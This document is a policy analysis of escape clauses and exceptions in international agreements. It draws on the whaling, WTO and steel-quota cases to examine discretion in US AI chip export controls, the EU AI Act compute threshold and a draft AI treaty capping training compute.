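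Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any members. This gives a baseline for how often states leave, but the count doesn't distinguish treaties with escape clauses from those without. Some withdrawals are also cooperative. In the International Labour Organization, for instance, ratifying a revised convention can automatically end a state's membership of the old one. None of these studies directly tests Rosendorff and Milner's prediction that an escape clause makes cooperation more durable.

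### From tariffs to caps that cannot be repaired

Results on tariffs apply best to caps where the harm from a breach can be repaired, such as oil quotas. They may apply poorly to limits on nuclear material or AI computing power, where a single breach may do permanent harm.

Averages are also a poor guide when a single use could do most of the damage. Even if none of the 150 uses of GATT's safeguard clause did lasting harm, that record would be statistically compatible with a risk of up to 2 per cent per use. This hardly matters for tariffs, but if every use of an override carried a 2 per cent risk of irreversible harm, 35 uses would make such harm more likely than not.

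The selection problem is also worse in these fields. Tariff researchers can compare thousands of products, but few agreements cap weapons or dangerous materials, and states that feared an irreparable breach may have refused an override or never signed. Such states may want monitoring instead. In Koremenos's sample, international organisations help monitor compliance with 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This suggests that negotiators of arms limits highly value finding out early about a breach, though it doesn't show that monitoring works better than an override.

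## How are disputes over an exception's scope settled?

Governments settle most disputes over exceptions by bargaining. When a dispute reaches a court or panel, the judges have generally refused to let a government decide alone whether its exception applies. Governments have not always complied with these rulings. China dropped its export quotas on rare earth metals after losing a case in 2014, but the United States kept its steel tariffs after losing one in 2022.

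Many disputes begin with a word the drafters left vague, such as "critical" in the ozone treaty or "emergency" in trade law. The vagueness causes more trouble when the state using the exception also judges whether it needs it, as the naval powers did in the 1930s. An exempt purpose can also hide ordinary production. Japan, for example, sold the meat of whales it killed for research, and critics considered the hunt commercial. Even when the purpose is genuine, the quantity may be much more than it requires.

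### How closely a judge looks

The outcome often depends on the standard of review. Suppose a treaty bans whaling except for research, a government permits the killing of 300 whales, and independent scientists think the research needs between 100 and 150.

If the exception is entirely self-judging, no court may examine the permit, so it stands. Under a good-faith standard, a court would strike it down only if the government did not believe its own reasons or the decision was absurd, so the permit for 300 would probably survive. A court that asks whether the number is reasonable would want an explanation for the extra 150 whales, but it would accept 140 even if the judges preferred 110. A court that decides the matter afresh would choose its own figure.

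Closer review makes an exception harder to abuse, but it requires judges to know more about whales, steel or military threats than they usually do.

### Whaling for research

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, used the reasonableness standard when Australia challenged Japan's whaling near Antarctica. The whaling convention lets a member license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number the member "thinks fit". In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, adopted a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, which freed it from the moratorium, but it withdrew the objection in 1986 and began whaling under research permits the following season.

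The summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) describes two programmes. The first killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, which started in 2005, had no end date and yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

Japan first argued that the judges could check only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The International Court of Justice held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the killing of whales is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court would ask whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had to explain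 the basis for its decision.

The judges did not define scientific research, rank Japan's research questions by value or inquire into officials' private motives. Selling the meat did not disqualify the programme, because the convention allows such sales. But Japan could not pay for the research by killing more whales than it justified.

Japan lost because it could not justify the numbers in its second programme. It had roughly doubled the minke target from the first programme, although the two had much the same aims and methods. By Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were too small to answer its questions. It had also planned six years of research for minke whales and twelve for the others. A longer study needs fewer whales each year, as Japan had found when it cut its first minke target from 825 to 300. Japan never explained how it would combine results from such different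 periods in a single model of the ecosystem.

Japan's actual catches weakened its case further. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. The table gives the minke figures, which come from the Court and from catch statistics published by FAO, the UN's food agency.

| Antarctic season | Minke target | Minke whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 850 | 853 |
| 2009/10 | 850 | 506 |
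| 2010/11 | 850 | 170 |
| 2011/12 | 850 | 266 |
| 2012/13 | 850 | 103 |
| 2013/14 | 850 | 251 |
| 2014/15 | None | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 a year | 333 a year |

Japan said it could still get useful results from the smaller catches, and the judges took this as a sign that the target had been too high. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, the programme had also produced only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to its objectives.

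In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had submitted its plan for review as the convention required. Japan therefore lost the permits even though it had followed the review procedure. In 1936, by contrast, the United States let Japan keep its extra submarines once Japan invoked the right article.

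Judge Owada, one of the four dissenting judges, objected to the majority's method of interpreting the convention. The court disclaimed any role in scientific policy but then examined sample sizes in detail, and there is some tension between the two. The best answer is that the judges asked Japan to explain how it had chosen its own number of whales and never decided the correct number themselves. Japan could offer little explanation.

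### What Japan did next

The order covered only the existing programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future whaling that was not for research, but the Court thought this unnecessary because the convention already forbade such whaling. Japanese ships went to the Antarctic again in 2014/15 and, according to DW's *Japan to resume Antarctic whaling*, returned with no catch.

Japan then designed a new programme in response to the Court's criticisms. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the hunts, lists the changes in its outline, *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*. They included a fixed term of twelve years, a more transparent calculation of the sample size, tests of non-lethal methods and a plan for seasons when the catch fell short. The target was 333 minke whales a year, and the ships caught exactly 333 in each of four seasons.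 Experts working for the whaling commission had said in 2015 that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales, but their advice did not bind Japan.

The judgment cut the permitted number by about 60 per cent, but the actual catch barely changed. It averaged 259 minke whales a season over the five seasons before the ruling and 266 over the five after it, including one season with no catch. Protest ships had disrupted some of the earlier hunts, so Japan might well have killed more whales without the ruling.

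Japan also made another lawsuit much harder. The Court can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and in October 2015 Japan filed a new declaration that excluded disputes over research on, or exploitation of, the living resources of the sea (Government of Japan, 2015). A state that keeps the right to change its acceptance can thus accept review and then withdraw from it after losing a case.

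In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. In its statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) blamed some members for caring only about protecting whales and refusing to consider a return to commercial whaling. The statement did not mention the judgment, so it is doubtful that the judgment caused Japan to leave. From July 2019 Japan hunted whales commercially in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It no longer needed a research exemption, because the moratorium no longer applied to it.

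### Who decides what security requires?

The security exception in the GATT leaves more to the judgment of the country that uses it. Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Lawyers disagree about whether the words "it considers" also apply to these conditions. If the words do, a member decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and the exception has no outer limit.

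The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* identifies a 2019 panel report as the first WTO ruling to discuss the security exception. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Central Asia. Ukraine complained in September 2016, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure.

In *Russia* (2019), a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that a member alone decides whether the security exception covers its measures. The panel held that whether there is a war or emergency is a fact that a panel can check. The member decides what its essential security interests are and what it must do to protect them, but it has to do so in good faith, and the measures must be at least plausible as protection. The less the emergency resembles armed conflict, the more the member must explain. Russia still won the case, and met this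 standard easily, because its relations with Ukraine had broken down into armed conflict.

To support its reading, the panel drew on the 1947 talks. Members of the American delegation had disagreed about whether each country should interpret the exception for itself, as the War Department's representative proposed. One delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape their duties on a pretext of security. The delegation voted in favor of outside review.

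A Dutch negotiator asked what counted as an emergency. He pointed out that some peace treaties from the war were still unsigned, so his country might claim an emergency to protect its farmers. The American delegate replied that the drafters had to allow real security measures without letting countries use security as a cover for commercial ones.

The record also gives some support to governments that want full discretion. The same American told the Australians that nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception was violating the charter, though an injured member could still seek some form of redress. The panel treated this as proof that the exception was subject to dispute settlement, but those governments can read it as ruling out any finding of a breach.

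### The American steel tariffs

In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries its military needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained to the WTO, and in December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States. They held that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war, and that a worldwide glut of steel did not qualify, so they did not have to decide whether the tariffs were a plausible way to protect American security.

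After the Russian case, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested that the United States and Saudi Arabia might need to reconsider their claim that the exception is self-judging. The United States maintained the claim, replying in 2022 that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to threats and that the rulings would not lead the United States to remove the tariffs. In 2025 it doubled the steel tariff to 50 per cent.

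There is a serious argument for the American position, but it mainly concerns what a country needs to do for its security, which the Russian test already leaves largely to the member. A government may be unable to show its intelligence to a trade panel and is unlikely to obey one on a question of national survival, so a ruling may only expose the WTO's weakness. The argument has less force on whether an emergency exists, because governments can usually answer that from public facts. Without some check, any tariff could be justified as a security measure.

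### Rulings without an appeal court

The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, knowing that nobody could hear the appeal. It had blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which normally has seven members, because it thought the body had exceeded its powers. The body has had too few members to take new cases since December 2019, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

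Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an unadopted report does not bind the losing country. A country that loses in 2026 can therefore block a ruling by appealing it, which leaves the winner without WTO authority to retaliate. Some members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

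Rulings on security exceptions were difficult to enforce even when the Appellate Body worked, and compliance now depends almost entirely on the losing government's willingness. A panel can still influence opinion, and the losing government may comply because it wants others to do the same.

### China's export quotas

Two older cases show how WTO review worked when the losing side could not block it. The GATT generally bans export quotas, so a country that wants one needs an exception. China limited exports of raw materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc, and later of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. The United States and the European Union challenged both sets of limits, joined by Mexico in the first case and Japan in the second.

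In the raw materials case, China relied partly on a rule that allows temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage. In January 2012 the Appellate Body rejected this defence for a high grade of bauxite. The limits did not appear temporary, because China had kept them in place for about a decade and had given no sign of when it would lift them.

In the rare earths case, China said it was limiting exports to conserve a natural resource. The relevant exception requires a country to restrict its own production or consumption alongside its exports. In 2014, the judges accepted that China was entitled to a conservation policy but found that its export quotas were designed to serve industrial goals. An export quota does little to keep ore in the ground if domestic factories can buy the ore that isn't exported.

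In both cases the judges compared the measure's structure with its stated purpose, much as in the whaling case. China ended the disputed export duties and quotas on the raw materials around the end of 2012. It ended the rare earth quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May.

China complied only until it had a stronger reason to restrict exports. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, citing national security. A country that loses a dispute under one exception may later invoke another that judges examine less closely.

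### Fishing quotas in eleven weeks

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which sets catch limits for jack mackerel and other fish on the high seas, has a much faster procedure. A member may object to a new limit only if it shows that the limit unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the organisation's convention or related international law. The member must also adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect. A small review panel examines the objection.

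Requiring an equivalent measure is much stricter than the whaling convention's objection procedure. A government that just wants more fish will struggle to design such a measure, because its extra catch would push the total over the limit unless someone else caught less.

Russia brought the first objection in 2013. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2013) dates it to 19 April. According to the Government of Chile's *Memorandum of the State of Chile*, Russia argued that members' division of the catch discriminated against it and that it had a record of fishing in 2010. The underlying issue was a baseline, as in many disputes over oil and coffee. The panel held its hearing on 1 July and ruled four days later, according to the Court's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013). The panel found that the limit discriminated unjustifiably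 against Russia, but that Russia's alternative was not equivalent, and it recommended a different one.

Ecuador objected on 28 March 2018 to its treatment under that year's limits. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2018) followed on 5 June and rejected Ecuador's objection on every point. The panel found no discrimination and no conflict with the convention, according to a summary from the University of British Columbia, and it did not accept Ecuador's alternative as equivalent. Russia objected again in 2023, and that panel ruled five days after its hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

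The first two panels ruled 77 and 69 days after the objection. A ruling in June or July leaves time to fish under that year's quota. The procedure is fast because the convention sets short deadlines and limits what an objector may argue. But the organisation has had only three such cases in more than a decade, too few to tell how members would behave if a panel ruled against a country with a very large fleet.

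### Hardship in the steel industry

Europe's steel quotas of the 1980s were subject to a much stronger court. In October 1980 the Commission, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community (a forerunner of the European Union), declared a crisis in the steel industry and capped each company's output. It could fine a company that exceeded its cap.

Article 14 of the quota decision was a hardship clause, which the European Court of Justice quoted in an early case. If the limits caused a company "exceptional problems", it could apply to the Commission with supporting documents. The Commission had to examine the case without delay and, "where appropriate", adapt the rules.

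The German steelmaker Klöckner tested this clause and the quota system around it in several lawsuits. In the European Court of Justice case *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), it argued that the Commission had to guarantee every company a minimum use of its plant. It also complained that several competitors received subsidies, which the Community's treaty banned. According to the court, Klöckner sued again after the Commission refused it a larger quota in October 1981, arguing that the Commission had misunderstood what exceptional difficulties were. In *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1983), Klöckner pleaded necessity.

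Klöckner lost because the quotas were meant to make every company produce less than it could, so idle plant was not exceptional. A plea of necessity had the same weakness, because many steelmakers were in danger at the time. If each could exceed its quota to save itself, the quotas would have protected none of them.

Another German company did better because its problem was more specific. The European Court of Justice's *Stahlwerke Peine-Salzgitter AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1988) concerned a particularly steep cut to the company's quota for one category of products. When the Commission refused relief, it had taken into account the company's position in other products. A 1991 judgment on BAILII held that the Commission could not lawfully do this when assessing hardship, and that from 1985 it must have known this from earlier rulings. The Community was therefore liable for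 the unlawful refusals.

The steel cases show that judges can give a vague hardship clause a workable meaning if enough cases reach them. By the late 1980s a company knew that general underuse of its plant would not qualify it for relief, but that a severe cut in one product might. The Community could also punish companies that ignored their quotas, and its judges could hold it liable for wrongly refusing an exception. Both powers are rare in agreements between states.

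### Speed, remedy and compliance

The table measures time from the complaint, objection or refusal to the ruling.

| Dispute | Time to ruling | Remedy | What the loser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling, International Court of Justice | 3 years 10 months | Order to revoke the permits | Stopped, then started a smaller programme and later left the treaty |
| Russian transit limits, WTO | 2 years 7 months | None, since Russia won | Nothing to comply with |
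| Chinese rare earth quotas, WTO | 2 years 5 months | Recommendation to comply, backed by possible retaliation | Ended the quotas within five months |
| American steel tariffs, WTO | 4 years 8 months | Recommendation to comply, blocked by the appeal | Kept the tariffs and later raised them |
| Jack mackerel quotas, review panels of 2013 and 2018 | 10 to 11 weeks | The original limit, or an alternative that the panel recommends | Ecuador was left with the original limit |
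| Klöckner's hardship claim, European Court of Justice | 1 year 7 months | None, since the refusal stood | Stayed liable to fines for overproduction |

The strictness of the test doesn't predict compliance very well. The whaling, rare earth and American steel rulings all rejected a government's stated reasons, but the governments responded very differently. Compliance probably depended more on how much the losing government had to give up. China could protect its industries in other ways, whereas the American government had made the tariffs a central part of its trade policy. These are only a few cases, and governments choose which disputes to take to court, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

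### Why governments usually bargain

Most quota disputes never reach any of these forums, partly because many agreements give no court the power to decide them. OPEC+ has no tribunal, and a state can usually avoid the International Court of Justice by withholding its consent. The dispute over Iraq's oil capacity went to consultants and then back to ministers, and the one over Australia's submarine fuel is still with negotiators and the IAEA's Board.

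Court cases can also outlast the quotas they challenge. If a country had challenged a quota for 2020 at the start of that year, and the case had taken as long as the whaling case, the judgment would have come in November 2023, nearly three years after the quota expired.

Judges are also better at deciding whether a country used an exception lawfully than at dividing a total among countries. Suppose five exporting countries each have 20 units of a total of 100, and a court decides that one of them deserves 25. The extra 5 units must come from the other four countries, which were not part of the case, or the total must rise to 105. A court generally can't trade those units for something else, such as a stricter rule on waivers, but ministers can, and the coffee exporters did so in 1968.

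A government that wins a narrow reading of an exception is also bound by that reading when it later wants to use the exception itself. This may be why WTO members went from 1995 to 2019 without a ruling on the security exception, since most of them could imagine needing it. Companies and campaign groups have less reason to avoid litigation. They take no part in the negotiations, which helps to explain why steelmakers sued over their quotas so often and why an environmental group, not a foreign government, challenged the American methyl bromide exemption in court.

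Bargaining can bring relief sooner than litigation, although it favours countries with something to offer. While the steel cases were under way, the European Union, Japan and Britain negotiated with the United States for quotas of steel exempt from the extra tariff. The four countries that won in December 2022 got no relief from their rulings. But the American government could end the negotiated deals when it chose, and it did so in March 2025.

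## What discretion do existing limits on AI compute contain?

No international agreement caps AI training or the computing power behind it. Existing limits are national or, in the European Union, regional. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but its officials can license otherwise prohibited sales. The EU puts extra duties on developers of very large models but lets them train models of any size. Other countries never agreed to the American limits, so they have no vote on who gets an exception.

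### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) commit the two sides only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In mid-November the warning channel was still not working, according to VOA (2026).

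Presidents Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A November 2024 accord already kept AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, and neither limits the size of the models a country may train.

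Existing chip controls would make a cap harder to negotiate. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chris McGuire, a former American official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

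### National allocations in the Diffusion Rule

The American *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 came closest to setting national caps on AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without limit. Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country had an allocation.

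BIS counted chips by their *total processing performance* (TPP), its measure of computing power. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, according to the unofficial copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards.

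A country could still obtain many more chips by other routes, most of which did not use up its allocation.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate number of chips | Counted towards the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle group | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Government assurances | Countries that made an arrangement with Washington | Up to double the allocation | 100,000 | Yes |
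| Small orders | Any buyer outside the embargoed group | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | No |
| National approved user | A company that met American security standards | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal approved user | A company based in the United States or an allied country | 7 per cent of its own computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25 per cent in all countries outside the allied group | Depends on the company | No |

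A country with an arrangement with Washington and two national approved users, each at its limit for 2027, could have held 740,000 chips, of which only 100,000 counted towards its allocation. The amount of computing power a country could have therefore depended mostly on which users BIS approved, rather than on the headline figure of 50,000 chips.

Approval gave a company access to extra chips but came with heavy conditions. The company had to stop depending on advanced chips from China and report its stock of chips twice a year. A national approved user from the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement.

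The rule also came close to capping training. Approved users could not train the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not release the trained parameters, or *weights*) outside the United States and the eighteen allies unless BIS allowed it. They could fine-tune such a model elsewhere, using up to 25 per cent of the computation used in its original training. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control on weights was to start at 10^26 operations.

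This threshold could rise without anyone deciding to raise it. A closed model was exempt from the control if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American limit by publishing a stronger model, much as Japan's refusal in 1937 raised the gun limit for navies that had signed a treaty without Japan. The design made sense because restricting a closed model does little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

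### How the rule ended

The allocations never took effect in practice. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, shortly before that period ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The caps stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). No clause in the rule provided for waiving the caps entirely.

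The announcement also caused confusion about which older controls remained in force. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS had to clarify that its 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Industry had opposed the rule from the start. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that a trade group warned the rule would discourage other countries from using American technology, and that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued it would not improve security. BIS never enforced the allocations, so there is no evidence on whether they would have slowed the spread of computing power or pushed buyers towards other suppliers.

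### Selling chips to China by licence

The United States has since used its licensing power to let some chips into China, the main target of its restrictions. The first was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The government stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed course that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

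On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a much more capable chip. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then, applicants could expect a refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include proof that enough chips remain available in the United States and tests of the chips in an American laboratory. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

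By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, so together they could buy up to about 750,000. That total is fifteen times what the Diffusion Rule had allotted to an ordinary country in the middle group, and the rule would have withheld such chips from China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives a higher limit of 100,000 for each buyer.

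Few of these chips have reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). James describes the first deliveries, in August, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. Together, these were less than 3 per cent of the 750,000. In November, Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders".

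The Chinese government also has discretion over AI chip imports and approves purchases case by case. Most of the chips each company may buy under its American licence have to stay outside mainland China. The number of chips that enter China therefore depends on whichever government allows fewer.

The American government's 25 per cent share of H200 sales revenue may also have put buyers off. To collect it legally, the government needs the chips to pass through American territory. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Beijing fears hidden vulnerabilities in the chips because of this detour.

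The charge on H200 sales goes to the government that decides whether to allow them, which gives that government a reason to approve more. Unlike the cost in Rosendorff and Milner's model, the charge therefore does not discourage overuse. It also does not compensate anyone whom the extra computing power might put at risk.

### Arguments for and against the sales

Supporters of the sales argue that a ban helps China's own chipmakers. Nvidia used to supply about 95 per cent of the country's advanced chips, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. A ban leaves that money to local competitors, who can spend it on developing better chips. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's products, they remain dependent on a supplier that the United States can cut off.

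Opponents argue that advanced chips could help China's armed forces and speed up its AI development. Bessent himself called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Washington can stop issuing licences at any time, but it can't take back chips already in a Chinese data centre.

The weak orders count against the case for selling, because Beijing steered companies towards domestic chips even when the H200 was available. An earlier offer might have worked better, before Chinese manufacturers improved and Beijing saw Washington block sales and then allow them again. But weak orders also mean that the sales have done little damage so far. The risk would grow quickly if Beijing changed its mind, since the United States has already approved far more chips than Chinese companies have taken.

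The limit on chip sales to China is also easy to change. Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a firm position, but a year earlier China could not buy even the H200. Such quick changes make it hard for Chinese companies to plan around American chips, which weakens the argument that licensed sales will keep them dependent.

### Renting chips in other countries

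Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as their data centres began to serve Chinese customers. This seemed lawful because, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

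A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is less than half the size of a small order under the Diffusion Rule. The rule also covers data centres that work together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

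A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide each case separately and has set no upper limit on what it may approve.

The one standing exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. A Chinese video company could therefore rent any number of chips to choose which clips its users see, but it would need a licensed data centre to generate clips on the same scale. The data centre's supplier has to report the arrangement, but an inspector might struggle to tell from outside what thousands of rented chips are computing, and a customer has an obvious reason to describe its work as recommendation. The ozone treaty's quarantine exemption has the same weakness.

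The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS can add more countries to the list.

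Under the US Diffusion Rule, Malaysian buyers had a published allocation and could expect approval until they reached it. They now have no allocation, and each application depends on how officials assess American security and Malaysia's export controls. Reviewing each application lets BIS respond to smuggling as it happens without setting an arbitrary limit, but a company planning a data centre for 2028 can't tell how many chips it will be allowed to buy.

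It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing at all. BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress has not passed it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, although many companies had understood the opposite. Officials also disagreed among themselves. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, which suggests that domestic politics affected at least its timing.

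### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold that triggers extra duties but does not cap training. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer may still train and sell the model, but the developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU can fine a developer that neglects these duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

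The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a model that can only predict the weather might use a great deal of computation but be unable to help anyone build a weapon, although such a narrow model may not count as general-purpose at all. The developer has to prove its case, and the duties apply if the Commission is not convinced.

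The Commission also has discretion to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This discretion matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. In deciding, the Commission considers the model's size, abilities and number of users, among other things. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

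The Commission can change the threshold for everyone by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission could raise the threshold if 10^25 FLOP came to cover too many ordinary models, or lower it if models below it became dangerous.

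These decisions have clearer limits than decisions on American chip licences. The Act states the grounds for them, and a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts, as steelmakers once did over their quotas. But their consequences are smaller. A developer that loses its case has to do more testing and reporting, while a Chinese company without an American licence may get no chips.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies automatically, whereas a government using the security exception in trade law has to invoke it and show that there is an emergency. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells the same model to an army and the public still has duties for the public version. A European government that trained a model solely for its armed forces would probably have no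 duties under the Act, however much computing power it used.

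## What overrides do draft AI treaties propose?

The most detailed draft AI treaty would let officials authorise training runs above its cap for uses they consider safe, and let one official change the cap for everyone for thirty days. The draft sets no numerical limit on either power. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

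Other researchers have proposed simpler rules. One draft treaty has no exceptions, and a related plan allows only one international laboratory to exceed the cap.

### The limits on training

Besides banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the 2025 draft caps post-training, which is further training of an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't realistically stop people from using those models, but the cap on post-training would stop anyone from changing them very much.

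Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility. Developers could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. To prevent secret runs, owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24.

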